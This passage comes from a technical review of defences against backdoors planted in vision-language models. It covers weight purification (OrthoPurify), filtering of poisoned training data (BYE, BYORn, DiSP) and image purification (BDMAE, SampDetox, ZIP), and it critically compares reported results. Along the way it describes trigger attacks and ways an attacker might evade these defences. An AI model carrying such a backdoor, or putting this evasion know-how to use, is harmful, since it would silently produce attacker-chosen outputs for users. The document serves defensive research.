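1. Subtract the public weights from the suspect ones to get the change, Δ*W*<sub>bd</sub> = *W*<sub>bd</sub> − *W*<sub>pre</sub>.
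2. Compute the SVD of this change and put its ten leading right singular vectors in the columns of a matrix *V*<sub>bd</sub>.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the public adapter on 64 clean samples for eight steps, and extract ten vectors from its change in the same way. Call them *V*<sub>pb</sub>.
4. Compute the principal angles between the two sets of directions.
5. Flag each direction in the suspect change whose angle exceeds 50°, and remove it from the suspect weights.

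Principal angles extend the angle between two lines to subspaces with several dimensions. The procedure pairs up directions from the two subspaces, starting with the closest pair. An angle near 0° means that the subspaces share a direction, and one near 90° means that a direction in one is almost absent from the other. Another SVD gives the angles:

$$V_{bd}^{\top}V_{pb}=P\,\mathrm{diag}(\cos\theta_1,\dots,\cos\theta_{10})\,Q^{\top}$$

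The flagged directions are the columns of *D* = *V*<sub>bd</sub>*P*<sub>F</sub>, where *P*<sub>F</sub> contains the columns of *P* whose angles exceed 50°. The repaired weights are

$$W_{pur}=W_{bd}-\Delta W_{bd}\,D\,D^{\top}$$

Yang and colleagues chose 50° after comparing backdoored adapters with fully trained clean ones. Most of the angles between their five leading directions were below 30°, but one was above 70° for every attack. They call this direction hijacking, because the backdoor takes over a direction that clean training would have used for the task. The singular values of the backdoored and clean weight changes were nearly identical, so a test based only on the size of the change would have missed the difference.

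#### A worked example

Consider a layer with three input features and two outputs, and compare the two leading directions instead of ten. Suppose the suspect fine-tuning and the short clean run made these changes:

$$\Delta W_{bd}=\begin{pmatrix}4&0&0\\0&0.84&2.88\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Delta W_{pb}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0&0\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The right singular vectors of the suspect change are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.28, 0.96), with singular values 4 and 3. Those of the clean change are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The product of the two sets is

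$$V_{bd}^{\top}V_{pb}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0.28\end{pmatrix}$$

The cosines are 1 and 0.28, so the angles are 0° and about 74°. The method keeps the shared direction and flags (0, 0.28, 0.96). Projection removes the whole second row of the suspect change:

$$\Delta W_{bd}-\Delta W_{bd}\,D\,D^{\top}=\begin{pmatrix}4&0&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose a clean picture has features (1, 1, 0) and the trigger raises the third feature to 1. Before the repair, the suspect change adds 0.84 to the second output for the clean picture and 3.72 for the triggered one. Afterwards it adds nothing for either picture, so this layer's change no longer distinguishes the two. The repair also removes the 0.84, which the model may have needed for its task. Projection can therefore reduce performance on clean inputs when a flagged direction also carries useful learning.

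#### Why a few training steps are enough

The reference adapter is far from fully trained, but the method needs only its directions. If successive steps use similar data, their gradients share the same dominant directions, and further training mainly makes the change larger. Yang and colleagues support this with a standard bound. If *E* is the difference between the average gradient over *T* steps and the true average μ, the angle Θ between their leading *k*-dimensional subspaces satisfies

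$$\sin\Theta\le\frac{\lVert E\rVert}{\sigma_k(\mu)-\sigma_{k+1}(\mu)}$$

The numerator shrinks roughly as 1/√*T*. The bound is tight only if there is a clear gap between the last singular value the method keeps and the next one. The bound also treats the gradients as independent samples, which is reasonable only while the weights have barely moved. The experiments agree with the theory, since after two steps the directions the short run flagged had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with those a fully trained clean model flagged.

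### How well OrthoPurify works

After repair with OrthoPurify, the attack success rate (ASR) was 0% in all 24 main tests. When LLaVA wrote captions, its CIDEr score after the repair was between 121.84 and 131.79. The score fell for only one attack, ISSBA, by less than two points. When Qwen3-VL answered questions, its V-score was between 79.95 and 86.00. The largest loss was for the VLOOD attack when LLaVA answered questions, where the score fell from 70.18 to 61.39.

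The Qwen3-VL captioning results are weaker evidence that the method preserves useful learning. CIDEr after OrthoPurify was between 64.94 and 74.06, excluding VLOOD, which had already damaged the model. The public adapter scored 68.84 in Liu and colleagues' tests, which used the same captioning prompt. Going back to the public adapter would therefore probably have done about as well, though the comparison is rough because the test images may differ.

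To check that the choice of directions matters, Yang and colleagues removed the same number of directions in two other ways. In one, they picked directions at random from the ten leading ones, repeating this with five seeds. In the other, they removed the directions that best matched the clean reference. The table gives the results on LLaVA captions.

| Attack | Directions removed | ASR, flagged | Mean ASR, random | ASR, best-matched | CIDEr, flagged | CIDEr, best-matched |
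|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 3 | 0% | 70.7% | 83.79% | 125.85 | 112.67 |
| Blended | 5 | 0% | 58.5% | 72.07% | 131.79 | 115.48 |
| WaNet | 4 | 0% | 60.2% | 0% | 126.20 | 110.34 |
| ISSBA | 6 | 0% | 36.9% | 0% | 125.12 | 115.64 |
| TrojVLM | 5 | 0% | 60.0% | 93.36% | 130.08 | 121.79 |
| VLOOD | 7 | 0% | 42.7% | 4.49% | 121.84 | 113.49 |

Removing random directions gave an ASR anywhere from 0% to 100%, depending on the seed. Removing the best-matched directions took away more of the fine-tuning in every case and still failed against three attacks. It succeeded against WaNet and ISSBA, which shows that a backdoor can also stop working when directions that the model uses for its ordinary task are removed. When Yang and colleagues kept only the flagged directions of the update, the ASR was low. The flagged directions are therefore necessary for the attack but not sufficient to produce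 it.

The method also works on backdoors outside the adapter. It lowered the ASR of BadVision, the attack on the image encoder, from 96.88% to 6.84%, while CIDEr rose from 121.09 to 123.12. It lowered the ASR to 0% for backdoors planted by fine-tuning all of LLaVA. Yang and colleagues also repaired a CLIP ViT-L/14 classifier with a BadNet backdoor, lowering its ASR from 95.29% to 0% with no loss of accuracy.

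#### What the method assumes

OrthoPurify's subtraction works only with the exact public checkpoint the supplier started from. A backdoor already in that checkpoint would cancel out in the subtraction, so the method would not remove it. The method also assumes that the backdoor lies in one of the leading directions and differs clearly from the effects of ordinary training. An attacker who knows the method can try to design a backdoor that violates these assumptions.

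The clean samples must also represent the supplier's task. With captions from Flickr30k, a different photograph collection, OrthoPurify still removed BadNet from LLaVA, but CIDEr fell from 121.48 to 111.80 instead of rising to 125.85. With samples from the question-answering task, CIDEr was 119.29. A model that had legitimately learned several skills might lose more performance, because the method would flag any strong direction that the samples did not cover. In their main tests, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned on one task at a time, so they did not plant a backdoor in such a model.

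The evidence also comes from a small group of researchers. OrthoPurify is an October 2026 preprint, and three of its authors, Bojun Yang, Zhifang Zhang and Lei Feng, also worked on CleanSight, one of the defences the preprint compares it with. Zhang and Feng also co-wrote the PSR work. No independent group has yet confirmed that OrthoPurify performs this well on backdoors from outside the preprint's own experiments.

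### When the defender holds the poisoned training data

The methods described so far don't need triggered pictures. A defender who fine-tuned the model on someone else's data has such pictures, mixed in with clean ones. Providers of fine-tuning services are often in this position, because they train models on examples that customers upload. The defender can remove the poisoned examples or correct their answers, then train again.

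#### Believe Your Eyes: filtering by attention

Rong, Huang and colleagues (2025) presented a filtering method called Believe Your Eyes (BYE) in their NeurIPS paper *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning*. They observed that a model with a patch backdoor concentrates its attention on the patch when the patch is present, but spreads it over the parts that matter for the question when the picture is clean.

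BYE first fine-tunes the model on the whole suspect dataset, backdoor included. It then runs every training example through this model and records how much attention the first answer token gives to each image token, averaged over the attention heads in each layer. If *A*<sub>t</sub> is the share that goes to image token *t*, the entropy

$$H=-\sum_t A_t\log A_t$$

measures how widely the attention spreads. With LLaVA's 576 image tokens, perfectly even attention gives an entropy of log 576 ≈ 6.36. Attention spread evenly over only nine tokens gives log 9 ≈ 2.20.

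Not every layer shows a useful difference. For each layer, BYE fits two bell curves to the entropies of all the examples and measures the gap between them:

$$\mathrm{BSI}=\frac{|\mu_1-\mu_2|}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}}$$

Here μ<sub>1</sub> and μ<sub>2</sub> are the centres of the curves, and σ<sub>1</sub> and σ<sub>2</sub> are their widths. The method keeps layers with a value of at least 2, averages each example's entropy over those layers, and fits two curves again. It discards the examples in the low-entropy group and fine-tunes the model on the rest. It needs no trusted samples.

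Rong and colleagues tested BYE on the open models LLaVA and InternVL2.5. They put a black square in the centre of 10% of the training pictures and used a fixed target phrase. The datasets cover science questions, diagram puzzles, photograph captions and questions about satellite images. Recall is the share of poisoned examples that BYE found.

| Dataset | LLaVA, ASR | LLaVA, recall | InternVL, ASR | InternVL, recall |
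|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 97.32% → 0.05% | 94.69% | 97.12% → 8.97% | 97.91% |
| IconQA | 87.85% → 0% | 86.40% | 92.13% → 6.87% | 91.00% |
| Flickr30k | 82.80% → 1.40% | 80.30% | 76.60% → 12.40% | 82.00% |
| RSVQA (satellite images) | 99.90% → 0% | 99.40% | 99.76% → 7.18% | 99.80% |

Clean performance stayed within three points of the poisoned model's. By contrast, randomly discarding 20% of the examples left the ASR above 76% in every case, because enough poisoned examples remained for the model to learn the backdoor.

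The number of missed examples does not explain the remaining ASR. BYE found a larger share of the poisoned examples for InternVL than for LLaVA on every dataset, yet InternVL always had the higher ASR afterwards. With InternVL on RSVQA, BYE missed about two of 1,000 poisoned examples, and the attack worked on 7.18% of images. With LLaVA on Flickr30k, it missed about 197, and the attack worked on 1.40%. The missed examples may be ones in which the patch had little influence, but that would not account for InternVL's results. The ASR of the retrained model therefore has to be measured, even when the filter's recall is high.

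BYE also depends on its threshold for selecting layers. Without the threshold, every layer contributed, and fewer than half of the examples that BYE discarded in the ScienceQA test were actually poisoned. Detection still worked well at a threshold of 2.5, but at 3.0 no layer qualified and BYE could not filter anything.

Rong and colleagues also moved the square to random positions and replaced it with a checkerboard, and the ASR stayed below 0.2%. These triggers are all patches, so attention can concentrate on them. Blended and WaNet alter the whole picture, so they may not produce the low entropy that BYE detects.

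#### BYORn: replacing implausible answers

A filter discards the whole example, including a picture and question that may be useful. *BYORn*, presented at ICML 2026, instead replaces the answer during fine-tuning. The method uses a pretrained model to identify training answers that make little sense for the picture and question, such as "You have been hacked lol" as a description of a parked motorcycle. The model being fine-tuned then generates a different answer to replace the suspicious one, which breaks the association between the trigger and the target output.

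In theory, lowering BYORn's training loss should also limit the loss on clean examples, because its training gradient matches that of an estimated upper bound on the average loss over clean data. In experiments, BYORn achieved a better trade-off between clean performance and attack success rate than earlier defences.

BYORn could in principle catch whole-picture triggers that leave attention unchanged, because its plausibility test does not depend on where the trigger is. It should have more trouble when the target output suits the picture. For example, an attacker who wanted a model to miss a pedestrian could use a caption that is accurate except that it leaves the pedestrian out, and a pretrained model might rate that caption as plausible. Label-consistent attacks on CLIP exploit the same weakness in defences that check for mismatched captions.

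#### DiSP: using the poisoned model to correct its own data

*Self-Purification Mitigates Backdoors in Multimodal Diffusion Language Models* (Wan, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents Diffusion Self-Purification (DiSP), which uses the backdoored model to rewrite the answers in a poisoned dataset. DiSP is designed for multimodal diffusion language models, which start with an answer made entirely of blank positions, called masks, and fill them in over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. These models can also handle masks in place of some image tokens, so DiSP masks image tokens to hide the trigger.

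The method starts with a model that has already learned the backdoor, and processes each training example as follows.

1. It gives the model the picture and question with a fully masked answer, and records the model's first predictions.
2. It estimates how much those predictions would change if a mask replaced each image token.
3. It masks the image tokens with the largest estimated effect.
4. The model answers the question from the remaining tokens, and this answer replaces the original one in the dataset.

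The defender then fine-tunes the model on the rewritten dataset. For image token *i*, the score in step 2 is

$$s_i=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta e_i^{\top}J_i^{\top}F J_i\,\Delta e_i,\qquad F=\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^{\top}$$

Δ*e*<sub>i</sub> is the difference between the token's vector and the mask's vector, *J*<sub>i</sub> describes how the model's output scores respond to a small change in the token, and *p* contains the predicted probabilities. The formula approximates the KL divergence between the predictions before and after the change, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Computing the formula exactly would require very large matrices, so Wan and colleagues estimate it with random probes.

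The idea behind the score is that a trigger largely determines the first predictions, so the tokens that contain it should score highest. Wan and colleagues tested this on LLaDA-V, an open diffusion model, with backdoors that made it refuse to answer, insert content or misclassify a picture. The ASR fell sharply as they masked more tokens. With 45% of the image tokens masked, the model kept about 90% of its original score on MMMU, a test of college-level questions with pictures. At 75%, the ASR of the refusal attack rose slightly, perhaps because the model refused when too little of the image was left to answer from.

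Retraining on the rewritten data reduced the ASR from over 90% to under 5% in most tests, with little change in performance on ordinary tasks. DiSP removed backdoors more effectively than retraining on only the clean examples in the original dataset, even though that alternative assumes a perfect filter. DiSP keeps the triggered pictures and pairs them with ordinary answers, so the training loss penalises the target output whenever the trigger appears. Clean examples alone don't directly correct the model's response to the trigger.

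The defender does not know which examples are poisoned, so DiSP rewrites all of them. This replaces even correct human answers with ones the model wrote with part of the image hidden, which could be a problem for a specialised task where the original answers contain knowledge that the model has not yet learned well. DiSP also does not transfer directly to LLaVA or Qwen3-VL, which generate one token at a time and have not learned to work with masked image tokens.

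## Transforming or reconstructing the image before the model sees it

A defender with only query access can still alter each image before sending it to the model, trying to break the trigger while leaving the image clear enough for the model to answer correctly. Researchers designed most of these methods for image classifiers. Some worked well there, but these methods usually fail on LLaVA.

### Simple transformations

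Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, which smooths away fine texture. When Zhang and colleagues tested blurring on LLaVA, they mixed the blurred picture with the original:

$$x'=(1-s)\,x+s\,\mathrm{Blur}(x,r),\qquad r=0.06\,s\,\min(H,W)$$

Here *s* is the strength, *r* is the blur radius, and *H* and *W* are the picture's height and width. They set *s* to 0.7, which gives a radius of about 20 pixels for a 640 × 480 photograph. The mixture still contains the original picture at 30% weight, so the trigger keeps 30% of its contrast. That may be enough to activate the backdoor, since a model can learn to respond to faint patterns, such as the 3% stripes that Singh and colleagues used on CLIP.

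Spatial transformations are meant to disrupt triggers that depend on position, size or orientation. Zhang and colleagues mirrored each picture from left to right, shrank it, padded it back to its original size, and rotated it by a random angle. At the strength they used, the angle ranged from −126° to 126°, so about 29% of pictures were rotated by more than 90°. They describe these changes as strong but semantics-preserving. The changes may preserve what the main object is, but they don't preserve which side of the picture it is on.

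Earlier tests on classifiers showed that a transformation strong enough to suppress the trigger also damages the image. *Mask and Restore* (Sun, Pang and colleagues, 2023) tested patch triggers on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Before any transformation, the ASR was 99.8% and clean accuracy was 82.3%. A weak blur lowered the ASR only to 96.1%, while a strong blur lowered it to 33.1% but also reduced accuracy to 76.0%. Shrinking and padding did somewhat better, with an ASR of 22.5% and an accuracy of 77.2% at the stronger setting.

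### Masking and reconstruction with BDMAE

Sun, Pang and colleagues designed BDMAE to change only the part of the picture that contains the trigger. It uses a masked autoencoder, a network trained to fill in missing parts of pictures. The autoencoder divides a picture into a 14 × 14 grid of squares and can produce a plausible restoration even when 75% of the squares are hidden. A trigger usually has nothing to do with the rest of the scene, so the restoration is unlikely to reproduce it.

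The method works as follows.

1. It hides a random 75% of the squares, restores them, and repeats this with different random masks.
2. It gives each square an image-based score, which is high if the restored square looks unlike the original.
3. It gives each square a label-based score, which is high if hiding the square often changes the classifier's prediction.
4. It refines both scores by hiding connected groups of suspicious squares and checking whether the prediction changes.
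5. It averages the two scores, replaces the squares above a threshold with their restorations, and sends the result to the classifier.

For *R* rounds with *M* masks each, the two scores are

$$S^{img}=\frac{1}{R}\sum_{o}\big[1-\mathrm{SSIM}(x,\tilde x_o)\big],\qquad S^{lab}=\frac{1}{RM}\sum_{o,i}m_{o,i}\,\mathbb{1}\big[f(\tilde x_{o,i})\ne f(x)\big]$$

SSIM is a standard measure of how similar two pictures look locally, *x̃*<sub>o</sub> is the combined restoration from round *o*, and *m*<sub>o,i</sub> marks the squares that a particular mask hid. The image-based score is better at finding large or complex triggers, and the label-based score at finding small ones. The final step blends restorations from several thresholds, and raises the thresholds if they would replace more than a quarter of the picture.

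On a 10-class subset of ImageNet, BDMAE cut the ASR from 89.2% to 3.9%, while clean accuracy fell from 89.5% to 83.9%. On the 100-class subset, clean accuracy fell further, from 82.3% to 69.5%, and the classifier was more accurate on triggered pictures after the defence (73.9%) than on clean ones. This is probably because hiding the main object of a clean picture also changes the prediction, so the label-based score can wrongly mark the object as a trigger.

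Sun, Pang and colleagues designed BDMAE for triggers that occupy a small area. They suggest transforming the whole image first if the trigger might cover all of it.

### Adding noise and removing it with SampDetox

A diffusion model is a network that learns to remove noise from pictures in small steps. If a defender adds enough noise to hide a trigger, the model should produce a picture without the trigger, because its training pictures contained none. However, heavy noise also hides the picture's real content.

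To find a way around this, Yang, Jia and colleagues (2024) measured in *SampDetox* how much noise it took to stop ten attacks on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32 × 32 pixel pictures in ten classes. Light noise easily destroyed triggers that hardly changed the picture's appearance. The triggers that needed heavy noise were conspicuous, so a program could locate them.

SampDetox therefore works in two stages. It first adds light noise to the whole picture. After *t* steps, the noisy picture is

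$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,z$$

where *x*<sub>0</sub> is the original, *z* is random noise, and ᾱ<sub>t</sub> falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as the number of steps grows. Yang, Jia and colleagues used 20 steps, after which the diffusion model removes the noise. A program then compares the result with the original at every pixel. Clean areas should look much as they did before, while an area with a conspicuous trigger should look different. The second stage adds noise again, with up to 120 steps' worth at the pixels that changed most, and removes it in the same way.

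Both stages are necessary. Against SIG's wave pattern, the first stage alone left the ASR at 92.33%, while the two together cut it to 11.03%. The restoration also matters, because adding noise without removing it reduced clean accuracy to 48–59%.

### Reconstructing the discarded detail with ZIP

*Black-box Backdoor Defense via Zero-shot Image Purification* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method called ZIP. It blurs the picture and converts it to greyscale, instead of adding noise, then uses a diffusion model to restore what these operations removed. It needs no clean samples and no access to the suspect model.

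The restoration has to resemble the original picture, so ZIP uses the transformed copy as a guide. Write *A* for the transformation and *A*<sup>†</sup> for an operation that expands the result back to full size. Any picture then splits into two parts:

$$x=A^{\dagger}A\,x+(I-A^{\dagger}A)\,x$$

The first part is the coarse content that survives the transformation. The second is the detail that the transformation removed. At each step of the reconstruction, ZIP corrects the current noisy picture *x*<sub>t</sub> to

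$$\hat x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,A^{\dagger}x^{A}+(I-A^{\dagger}A)\,x_t+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,A^{\dagger}A\,\epsilon_t$$

Here *x*<sup>A</sup> is the transformed picture and ε<sub>t</sub> is the diffusion model's estimate of the noise. The formula takes the coarse content from the transformed picture and the detail from the diffusion model.

To see which triggers this can remove, consider a row of four pixels with brightness values 10, 14, 20 and 24, and suppose *A* averages each pair. The guide is then 12 and 22. A trigger that adds 4 to the first pixel and subtracts 4 from the second leaves both averages unchanged, so the reconstruction receives no information about it. If the trigger instead adds 4 to both pixels, the first average rises to 16, and the guide steers the reconstruction towards a picture that still contains the trigger.

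An exact formula would subtract the coarse part of the trigger, but the defender doesn't know what that is. Shi and colleagues omit this term, arguing that triggers are usually faint and that the term is negligible early in the reconstruction. They modify the formula for later steps, where the term becomes larger.

### What the classifier tests showed

Yang, Jia and colleagues compared the three reconstruction methods on CIFAR-10. *Lite-BD* (2026) later repeated some of these tests and got very different results for patches. The table gives the ASR after each defence.

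| Attack | No defence | BDMAE | ZIP | SampDetox | ZIP in *Lite-BD* | SampDetox in *Lite-BD* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 99.97% | 2.32% | 7.17% | 2.11% | 100% | 98.8% |
| SIG | 98.50% | 96.65% | 36.58% | 11.03% | 92.0% | 30.7% |
| Blended | 99.51% | 96.46% | 8.72% | 1.96% | 6.4% | 6.3% |
| WaNet | 91.05% | 50.63% | 8.36% | 5.59% | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| ISSBA | 95.96% | 22.39% | 1.79% | 1.60% | – | – |

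BDMAE removed patches but not patterns that covered the picture, as its designers expected. The results for ZIP and SampDetox agree closely on Blended and WaNet, but a defence that almost eliminated BadNet in one set of tests did almost nothing against it in the other. The patches may have differed in size or contrast, or the defences in their settings. Either way, a good result against one patch doesn't show that a defence removes patches in general.

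*BDFirewall* (2025) attributes ZIP's failures to applying the same transformation to the whole image regardless of the trigger. It proposes handling different kinds of trigger in successive stages.

### The comparison on LLaVA

Zhang and colleagues tested all five approaches on LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion parameters. They planted each backdoor in the adapter. SampDetox used its original settings, and ZIP used an 8-pixel blur.

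BDMAE required a larger change because LLaVA writes an answer instead of choosing a class. Zhang and colleagues kept only the image-based score, so their version lacks the score that is better at finding small triggers. The refinement step also needs class predictions, so they presumably dropped it too. Their results are therefore weak evidence about how a version of BDMAE would perform if it compared LLaVA's written answers with and without each part of the picture.

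The table shows results on VQAv2, a large set of questions about photographs. Each cell gives the ASR, then the V-score on clean pictures.

| Attack | No defence | Blur | Spatial transformation | BDMAE | SampDetox | ZIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 100%, 62.89 | 100%, 58.98 | 82.81%, 56.51 | 88.28%, 29.30 | 94.53%, 61.59 | 80.47%, 59.38 |
| Blended | 100%, 67.06 | 100%, 41.02 | 97.66%, 55.08 | 100%, 26.82 | 98.83%, 64.97 | 84.77%, 64.06 |
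| ISSBA | 98.83%, 65.49 | 98.44%, 61.46 | 100%, 9.38 | 100%, 36.46 | 98.05%, 60.81 | 74.22%, 65.49 |
| WaNet | 100%, 68.10 | 99.22%, 27.47 | 92.58%, 12.24 | 99.22%, 5.73 | 95.31%, 63.02 | 7.03%, 66.15 |
| TrojVLM | 100%, 68.36 | 100%, 67.71 | 89.84%, 62.76 | 80.86%, 62.50 | 98.44%, 68.36 | 85.94%, 66.15 |
| VLOOD | 100%, 53.65 | 100%, 67.32 | 93.36%, 63.02 | 86.33%, 61.20 | 99.61%, 67.58 | 95.31%, 63.15 |

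ZIP's result against WaNet is the only clear success. Every other combination left the ASR at 74% or higher, and blur left it above 98% for every attack. Most of the reported rates are multiples of 1/256, which suggests that each was measured on 256 test pictures. If so, WaNet still worked on 18 of the 256 pictures after ZIP, and differences of a few percentage points between the other results could easily be due to chance.

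#### Some transformations activate the backdoor

The spatial transformation cut the V-score of the ISSBA model from 65.49 to 9.38. The difficulty of understanding mirrored and rotated pictures explains only a small part of this drop, because the same transformation lowered the scores of the BadNet and TrojVLM models by only about six points each.

This pattern better fits Zhang and colleagues' explanation for such drops, which is that the model often writes the attacker's phrase when describing clean pictures. ISSBA and WaNet slightly change fine pixel structure. Shrinking and rotating a picture also change it, because the computer interpolates new pixel values from the old ones. A model that has learned to respond to small pixel irregularities may mistake these changes for the trigger. Blur and BDMAE's smooth restorations could have the same effect, which would explain why both also ruined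 the WaNet model's clean score.

If this is right, the spatial transformation may have destroyed the ISSBA trigger and activated the backdoor itself, so the 100% ASR measured afterwards doesn't show that the trigger survived. Counting target outputs on transformed clean pictures would test whether the transformation activates the backdoor. If it does, users are worse off than with no defence, because pictures that nobody tampered with now produce the attacker's output.

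#### Captions

Several methods did better when LLaVA wrote captions. The table gives the ASR on COCO.

| Defence | BadNet | Blended | ISSBA | WaNet | TrojVLM | VLOOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.22% | 99.61% | 98.05% | 98.83% | 100% | 100% |
| Blur | 84.77% | 97.27% | 99.61% | 99.22% | 98.83% | 99.61% |
| Spatial transformation | 31.25% | 87.50% | 43.75% | 59.38% | 94.14% | 96.88% |
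| BDMAE | 26.95% | 96.09% | 96.48% | 98.83% | 77.73% | 85.16% |
| SampDetox | 40.62% | 90.23% | 92.58% | 87.50% | 96.09% | 94.53% |
| ZIP | 34.25% | 65.23% | 54.69% | 5.86% | 89.84% | 89.45% |

Every method except blur made BadNet much weaker, with little loss of caption quality. The BadNet model's CIDEr score fell most with ZIP, from 135.70 to 125.79. But the attack still worked on a quarter to two-fifths of pictures, which is a serious problem because an attacker can submit another picture.

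### Why the results vary so much

Each method removes only certain kinds of information, so whether it works depends on the type of trigger. ZIP's 8-pixel blur removes fine detail, which probably makes up most of WaNet's slight distortions. A patch 30 pixels wide is larger than the blur, so it loses its texture but can remain as a smooth square of its average brightness. The large shapes in the Blended attack's faint Hello Kitty picture also survive blurring. This fits the four-pixel example above and would explain why ZIP stopped WaNet on LLaVA but not BadNet or Blended.

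Image size may partly explain why ZIP stopped Blended on CIFAR-10. An 8-pixel blur covers a quarter of the width of a CIFAR-10 image but only about 2% of the width of LLaVA's 336 × 336 input. If the same setting applies to both, the blur erases shapes that are much larger relative to the image on CIFAR-10.

Image size should also matter for SampDetox. A network can combine evidence from many pixels, which partly cancels out random noise. A trigger that covers the whole picture occupies about 110 times as many pixels at LLaVA's resolution as on CIFAR-10, so in principle the network could detect it through about √110, or ten, times as much noise. Zhang and colleagues kept the noise settings that Yang, Jia and colleagues had chosen on CIFAR-10, so SampDetox may have added too little noise. Stronger noise might remove more triggers, but it would also remove more of the picture.

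The difference between captions and questions is harder to explain because the training data changes too. On Flickr8k, a smaller caption dataset, ZIP left BadNet at 58.11% instead of 34.25%. The spatial transformation cut VLOOD to 13.28%, compared with 96.88% on COCO. Those two tests used the same model, task and type of trigger. The details of each poisoned training run therefore seem to matter at least as much as whether the model writes captions or answers questions, and a defender doesn't know those details.

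The clean scores varied between datasets as well. ZIP lowered the TrojVLM model's V-score by only about two points on VQAv2, but from 52.67 to 16.02 on OKVQA, where SampDetox had almost the same effect. OKVQA's questions require outside knowledge, but both datasets take their pictures from COCO, so reconstruction alone is unlikely to explain the difference. False activation is again a possible cause.

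ZIP's results depended heavily on the type of model. Zhang and colleagues tested the method on three other models and on a LLaVA backdoor planted in LoRA weights, again using VQAv2.

| Model | BadNet ASR | Blended ASR | ISSBA ASR | V-score before ZIP | V-score after ZIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B, LoRA | 81.64% | 74.61% | 67.97% | 63.54–64.35 | 59.90–62.66 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 86.33% | 78.12% | 76.17% | 73.83–77.34 | 71.61–72.92 |
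| InstructBLIP 7B | 28.26% | 19.63% | 12.89% | 65.87–67.06 | 51.85–58.07 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 98.05% | 91.02% | 55.08% | 74.61–76.95 | 65.49–69.27 |

ZIP worked far better on InstructBLIP, which passes the picture through a module called a Q-Former before the language model receives it. The Q-Former extracts a compact set of visual tokens and may drop weak traces of the trigger. However, InstructBLIP also lost between 9 and 14 points on clean pictures, considerably more than LLaVA, so it may just be more sensitive to any change in the picture. Moving from the 7-billion-parameter to the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA made little difference.

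Evidence from other groups is limited. In *BadToken*, Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2025) planted a different kind of backdoor in the generative models LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-v2. It changes single words in an otherwise normal answer, such as "red" to "green", or adds a short passage. They tested the attack against input purification and fine-tuning, and say the results confirm that it is a threat. *Lite-BD* and *BDFirewall* concern classifiers, so they can't confirm the results on generative models.

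### Whether LLaVA's backdoors resist pixel changes more than CLIP's

To explain these failures, Zhang and colleagues argue that changing pixels disrupts a backdoor in CLIP but barely affects one in LLaVA, because LLaVA's backdoors depend on abnormal attention between picture and text instead of low-level visual features. In the figure they offer as evidence, strengthening a spatial transformation lowers the ASR of a backdoored CLIP model but only slightly lowers that of a backdoored LLaVA model. LLaVA's ASR fell quickly to zero when they made the model spread its attention more evenly over the picture, even though the trigger's pixels were intact.

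The attention result, which led to the design of CleanSight, shows that the backdoor needs uneven attention to operate. The pixels still matter, because the model can detect the trigger only through them. A transformation that removed every trace of the trigger would stop the attack on LLaVA too, unless the transformation itself activated the backdoor.

The comparison with CLIP is weaker evidence because the two models differ in several ways. CLIP learned its backdoor while training from scratch on poisoned data, whereas LLaVA learned its own during a short fine-tuning run on data that was half poisoned. CLIP's output is a choice between classes, which a small shift in the image vector can change, while LLaVA learned to produce one fixed phrase. Any of these differences could make LLaVA's backdoor look more robust, even if attention plays no role.

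Other results also conflict with a general version of the claim. ZIP almost stopped WaNet on LLaVA across all four datasets, with ASRs between 1.95% and 7.03%, and it weakened all three attacks on InstructBLIP. Training from scratch also doesn't necessarily make a backdoor fragile. The standard classifiers in these tests usually learn their backdoors while being trained from scratch, and *Lite-BD* found that BadNet still worked on every CIFAR-10 picture after ZIP.

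The evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that the usual pixel-level methods, at their usual settings, don't protect LLaVA against most standard triggers. A fairer comparison with CLIP would plant the same trigger in both models at the same poisoning rate and apply the same transformations. It would also count target outputs on clean images, to distinguish false activations from triggers that survived the transformations.

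### Correct answers that a transformation makes wrong

Transforming an image can make a model's answer about the original wrong, even when the model has no backdoor and describes the altered image perfectly. The examples below follow from what each operation does to an image.

| Question | Correct answer | Change to the picture | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which side of the plate is the cup on? | Left | Mirroring | The model says "right" |
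| What time does the clock show? | Three o'clock | Mirroring | The hands now show nine o'clock |
| What is above the sofa? | A painting | Rotation by 90° | The painting is now beside the sofa |
| What colour is the umbrella? | Red | Greyscale and reconstruction | The model may report a colour that the reconstruction invented |
| What does the sign say? | "Exit 14" | Blur and reconstruction | The sign may contain different letters or digits |
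| How many birds are on the wire? | Three | Masking and reconstruction | The restoration may replace a bird with sky |

Mirroring causes the most predictable errors. A defender can avoid them by not mirroring the image, but rotating it still changes what is above, below or beside an object.

How accurately the reconstruction restores colour depends on the information it receives. If greyscaling takes a plain average of the three colour channels, pure red and pure green become the same grey. The diffusion model can infer that grass is green, but not the colour of an umbrella. A blurred colour copy would preserve the colour of large areas, but the lamp of a distant traffic light would blend into its surroundings. A defence could then accidentally turn a red light green, the same error that Yuan and colleagues' attack causes deliberately.

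Purification degrades text and small objects because they consist of fine detail. Averaging 8-pixel blocks leaves a letter 16 pixels high with only two rows of values. The diffusion model can draw a sharp letter from these values, but many letters would fit them. A wrong letter may be more misleading than a blurred one, because nothing in the image shows the user's model that the text is invented. *SemPurify* (2026) also notes that ZIP's restoration can alter fine visual details. Sun, Pang and colleagues suggested that another diffusion method had poor accuracy on faces for a similar reason, since recognising a person depends on small features.

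A different risk with BDMAE is that it could remove real objects. It looks for areas that are hard to predict from the rest of the image, and a warning sticker on a machine or a small toy on a road is as hard to predict as a trigger patch. Restoring the area would remove something the user might need to know about.

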